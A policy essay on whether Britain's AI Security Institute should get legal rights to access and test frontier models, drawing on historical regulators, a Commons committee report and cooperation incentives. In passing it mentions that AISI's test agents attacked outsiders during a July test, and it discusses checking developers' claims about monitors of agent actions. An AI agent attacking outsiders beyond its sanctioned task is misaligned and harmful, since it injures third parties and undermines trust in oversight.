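People often cite the US Atomic Energy Commission as a warning against combined bodies. From 1954 it encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and regulated the stations' safety. In public hearings that began in 1972, some researchers at the commission's own laboratories expressed doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. Critics accused the commission of playing down such doubts to help the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved nuclear development to another agency.

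This is a poor argument against combining research with enforcement, because Congress objected to one body promoting and regulating the same technology. The same 1974 law gave the new regulator its own research office, since a regulator that relied entirely on the industry or its promoters for evidence would have had trouble checking their claims.

On this view, CAISI is currently a bad place to put enforcement powers, because one of its tasks is to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. AISI's remit conflicts less with enforcement, but that could change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British AI testing industry, partly by setting requirements that British firms could meet to win government contracts. They concede that ministers would have to widen its mandate deliberately. If AISI could also order developers to buy tests, it would create customers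 for the firms it was supporting.

The nuclear comparison also fails because a regulator has more chances to inspect a power station than an AI model. A power station takes years to build and stays where it is, whereas a developer can copy a finished model to another continent in hours.

### The 1983 advice on separation

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) considered the general question of whether a separate organisation would assess risks better than the regulatory agencies themselves. An industry group and a bill in Congress had both proposed such an organisation. The US National Research Council, part of the National Academies, set up a committee to examine the idea. Companies and campaigners had been fighting bitterly over how agencies judged the danger of cancer-causing chemicals.

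The National Academies report called for a clear distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but advised against a wholly separate institution. The committee thought the benefits of more separation were uncertain, and that reorganising the agencies could cause considerable disruption and confusion. It preferred that agencies write down their assessment of a risk before deciding whether to regulate it, have independent scientists review the assessment, and follow uniform guidelines so that they didn't choose assumptions to get the answer they wanted.

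William Ruckelshaus, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, made the same distinction between science and policy that year. He said risk assessment "must be based on scientific evidence and scientific consensus only", as quoted in Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991). A combined agency like his could still meet that standard if it kept its risk assessments separate from its policy documents.

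The EU AI Office could fairly easily follow this advice. Its evaluators could finish their report on a model and have outside scientists check it before the enforcement staff decided whether to act. Anyone who suspected the Office of exaggerating a danger to justify a fine could then compare the report with the decision.

In Britain, the argument about disruption supports keeping research separate from regulation. In 1983 American regulators already did their own assessments, so separation would have broken up working teams. AISI is already separate, so merging it into a regulator would cause the disruption the committee wanted to avoid.

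Specialists were scarce then too. According to the National Academies, OSHA and NIOSH had small staffs or lacked some of the expertise they needed, and relied very heavily on contractors and outside scientists. Legal powers had not given either agency the experts it needed. If a country sets up both a research body and a regulator for frontier AI, the two will have to share specialists, or one of them will be weak.

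### The committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It calls AISI's work invaluable but points out that, while cooperation is voluntary, a developer can withhold a new model from AISI until launch, not report an incident, or ignore the government's view that a model is unsafe. MPs had questioned AISI's director and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in October.

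The committee makes recommendations on ten gaps. The table lists them and adds an estimate of how far a right of access for AISI would close each one.

| Gap | Would a right of access close it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | No, because Parliament or ministers have to choose them |
| No statutory powers for model access | Yes |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Mostly, if AISI can examine safeguards as well as models |
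| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release | Partly; AISI could see the controls but not order better ones |
| No safety evidence required before release | Partly; AISI could test the model, but the developer would not have to prove it safe |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Partly; AISI could ask about incidents it already suspected |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | No |
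| Weak safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing weights | No |
| Inadequate liability and redress | No |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

So a right of access would close one gap and most of another, help with three and leave five unchanged. It is a modest step, as supporters sometimes say, but their claim that it would solve the main problem holds only if the main problem is a lack of knowledge.

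Independent verification is difficult because AISI can test a model's abilities without learning whether the developer's safety case is sound. For example, a developer might claim that its monitors catch 99% of unauthorised actions by agents inside the company. To check that, AISI would need access to the monitors and the logs, and probably an interview with the engineers. A law that mentioned only "models" would not give it any of these.

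The committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, must decide what level of risk is acceptable. That fits better with a system in which AISI reports and a minister or regulator can stop a release than with one in which AISI's directors can block a model themselves.

The committee doesn't think any single law would be enough. It suggests combining targeted legislation with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also wants the government to explain how old and new laws would fit together.

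### The government's response so far

Ministers normally have two months to answer a committee, but they had not published a formal reply by early December. Their statements elsewhere have differed. At the Labour Party conference in the autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

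John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese's publication partner that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but that is different from a ban. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would not resolve the committee's concern, which is largely about models built abroad and used in Britain.

On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Burnham then set out four guardrails. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told the Prime Minister that they echoed many of the principles in its report, which is fair for incident reports and independent checks. However, the Prime Minister's Office offered companies AISI's help with evaluation and did not propose a right to demand their models, let alone to stop a release. It also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. This at least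 gives ministers a forum for considering AISI's findings, and the Cabinet committee could decide quickly whether to ask Parliament for powers.

### Would companies stop cooperating?

A legal right of access might lead developers to send fewer engineers and more lawyers to meetings with AISI. This is the most serious objection to such a right, because AISI learns a lot from informal conversations. How much it matters depends on how many models developers would share voluntarily.

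Suppose companies release 12 important models in a year, each with one serious flaw. Suppose also that AISI finds the flaw 60% of the time when the developer is willing, but only 40% of the time when the developer does the legal minimum. If a new law required access to every model and all developers did the legal minimum, AISI would test all 12 and find an average of 4.8 flaws (12 × 0.4). Without the law, it would find as many by testing eight models from willing developers (8 × 0.6). The law would therefore help AISI find more flaws only if developers would otherwise withhold more than four of the 12 models.

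That assumes every developer would become less helpful. If half of them stayed as helpful as before, AISI would find 6 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.4 = 6 flaws, and a voluntary system would have to cover 10 models to match it. Some probably would stay helpful, since manufacturers lend engineers to the NTSB despite its subpoenas, and a developer would still get free expert advice about its safeguards. The models that developers would prefer to withhold may be the ones that most need testing, in which case counting flaws overstates the value of the voluntary system.

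Fines would strain AISI's relationship with developers more than a right of access would. If every flaw a developer showed AISI could become evidence for a fine, the developer's lawyers would have good reason to keep its engineers quiet. Parliament could reduce this problem by letting AISI warn a regulator about a danger but barring the regulator from using AISI's confidential interviews to set a fine. The regulator would then waste time collecting some evidence that AISI already had.

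Developers could also object that AISI's agents attacked outsiders during the July test. A company might not want to hand its most capable model to a laboratory where that had happened. The law could let AISI test models on the developer's computers, so it would never hold the weights, and could have outsiders inspect AISI's security. Developers would also trust AISI more if it accepted obligations along with its new powers.

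### Would the scientists leave?

Many of AISI's researchers took a pay cut to study unreleased models with few restrictions on how they worked. They might not enjoy writing witness statements or treating every meeting with a developer as a possible legal dispute. This problem would be worst in a body that did both research and enforcement, because enforcement tends to take priority when a deadline approaches.

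It's hard to know how many people would leave. AISI has already lost senior staff without having any powers. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, appeared before MPs in October as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Some researchers might be more likely to stay if developers could no longer cut off their work by withdrawing a model. A right of access would need only a few lawyers, so most scientists' daily work would change little.

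### Can Britain compel a foreign company?

The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. An order to a company with no staff, property or customers in Britain would have no effect.

Most of the American developers have British customers, and several have offices in London. Britain could therefore do what the EU does and impose duties on any company that sells a model in its market, wherever the company is based. A company that already sells one model in Britain would have to let AISI test its next one. If it refused, AISI could apply to a court for an order, so it would not need the power to impose fines.

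The threat has limits. Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a developer might launch late in Britain or not at all. Apple postponed some AI features in the EU in 2024, blaming the bloc's competition rules. If that happened in Britain with the best models, British businesses would lose access to them, while criminals elsewhere could still use them against British targets.

The US government could cause more trouble. In September it only asked developers to hold models back from AISI. If it passed a law against sharing them and British law required it, a developer would have to break one of the two laws. The two countries have solved a similar problem before. American law generally stops American companies from giving the content of messages directly to foreign police, but an agreement in force since October 2022 makes an exception for British investigations of serious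 crime. A comparable agreement on model testing would help AISI more than an Act of Parliament that the US government opposed, though the Act might give Britain something to bargain with.

AISI can download and test Chinese open-weight models without permission as soon as the developer publishes the weights, so a legal right of access would only let it test them in the weeks before release. A Chinese developer with no business in Britain could ignore a request for early access anyway.

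### Would the law arrive too late?

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make developers' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described the government as already drafting the bill. Two years later, Parliament has not passed such a law.

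Ministers' hesitation caused more of the delay than Parliament's procedures did. Parliament passed its main emergency law on COVID-19 in under a week in March 2020. Creating a complicated regulator that quickly would be unwise, but a right of access could fit into a few pages, with ministers adding the technical details later. Adding it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be quicker still, if the parliamentary authorities accepted that an amendment about AI models was within the bill's scope.

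The law would still need careful drafting to settle whether AISI gets early checkpoints and internal models, how many weeks it has to test them, and whether it sees the chain of thought. It should also say who else gets access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access for governments, independent evaluators and the security researchers who defend networks. A right for AISI would not help an evaluator like METR, or a hospital that wants to use a new model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do.

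### Facts that would decide it

Much of this dispute is about how developers behave, so better records could settle part of it. AISI could publish how many important models it asked to test in a year, how many it received, and how long it had with each. If developers handed over nearly all of them with enough time for testing, a legal right of access would add little and might reduce goodwill. If they withheld several, or regularly delivered them two days before launch, the voluntary system would not be serving its main purpose.

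Once the EU's AI Office has used its power to demand access to a few models, it could compare findings with AISI on models that both have tested. If AISI's scientists, who rely on developers' consent, consistently saw more of the safeguards and found more flaws, that would support keeping research separate from enforcement. If the Office found as much, the worry about losing developers' goodwill would look exaggerated.

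Neither comparison shows whether anybody needs a power to stop a release. That depends mainly on how often developers release a model after AISI has told them it is too dangerous to release. Nobody outside the government and the companies knows whether this has ever happened. If it has happened even once with a model capable of mass harm, letting AISI see more models won't be enough, and Parliament will need to give a minister or a regulator the power to block releases. If developers have always waited when AISI asked them to, ministers could start by giving AISI a right of access to models, though they would still have to consider how a company might behave if a rival were about to launch first.
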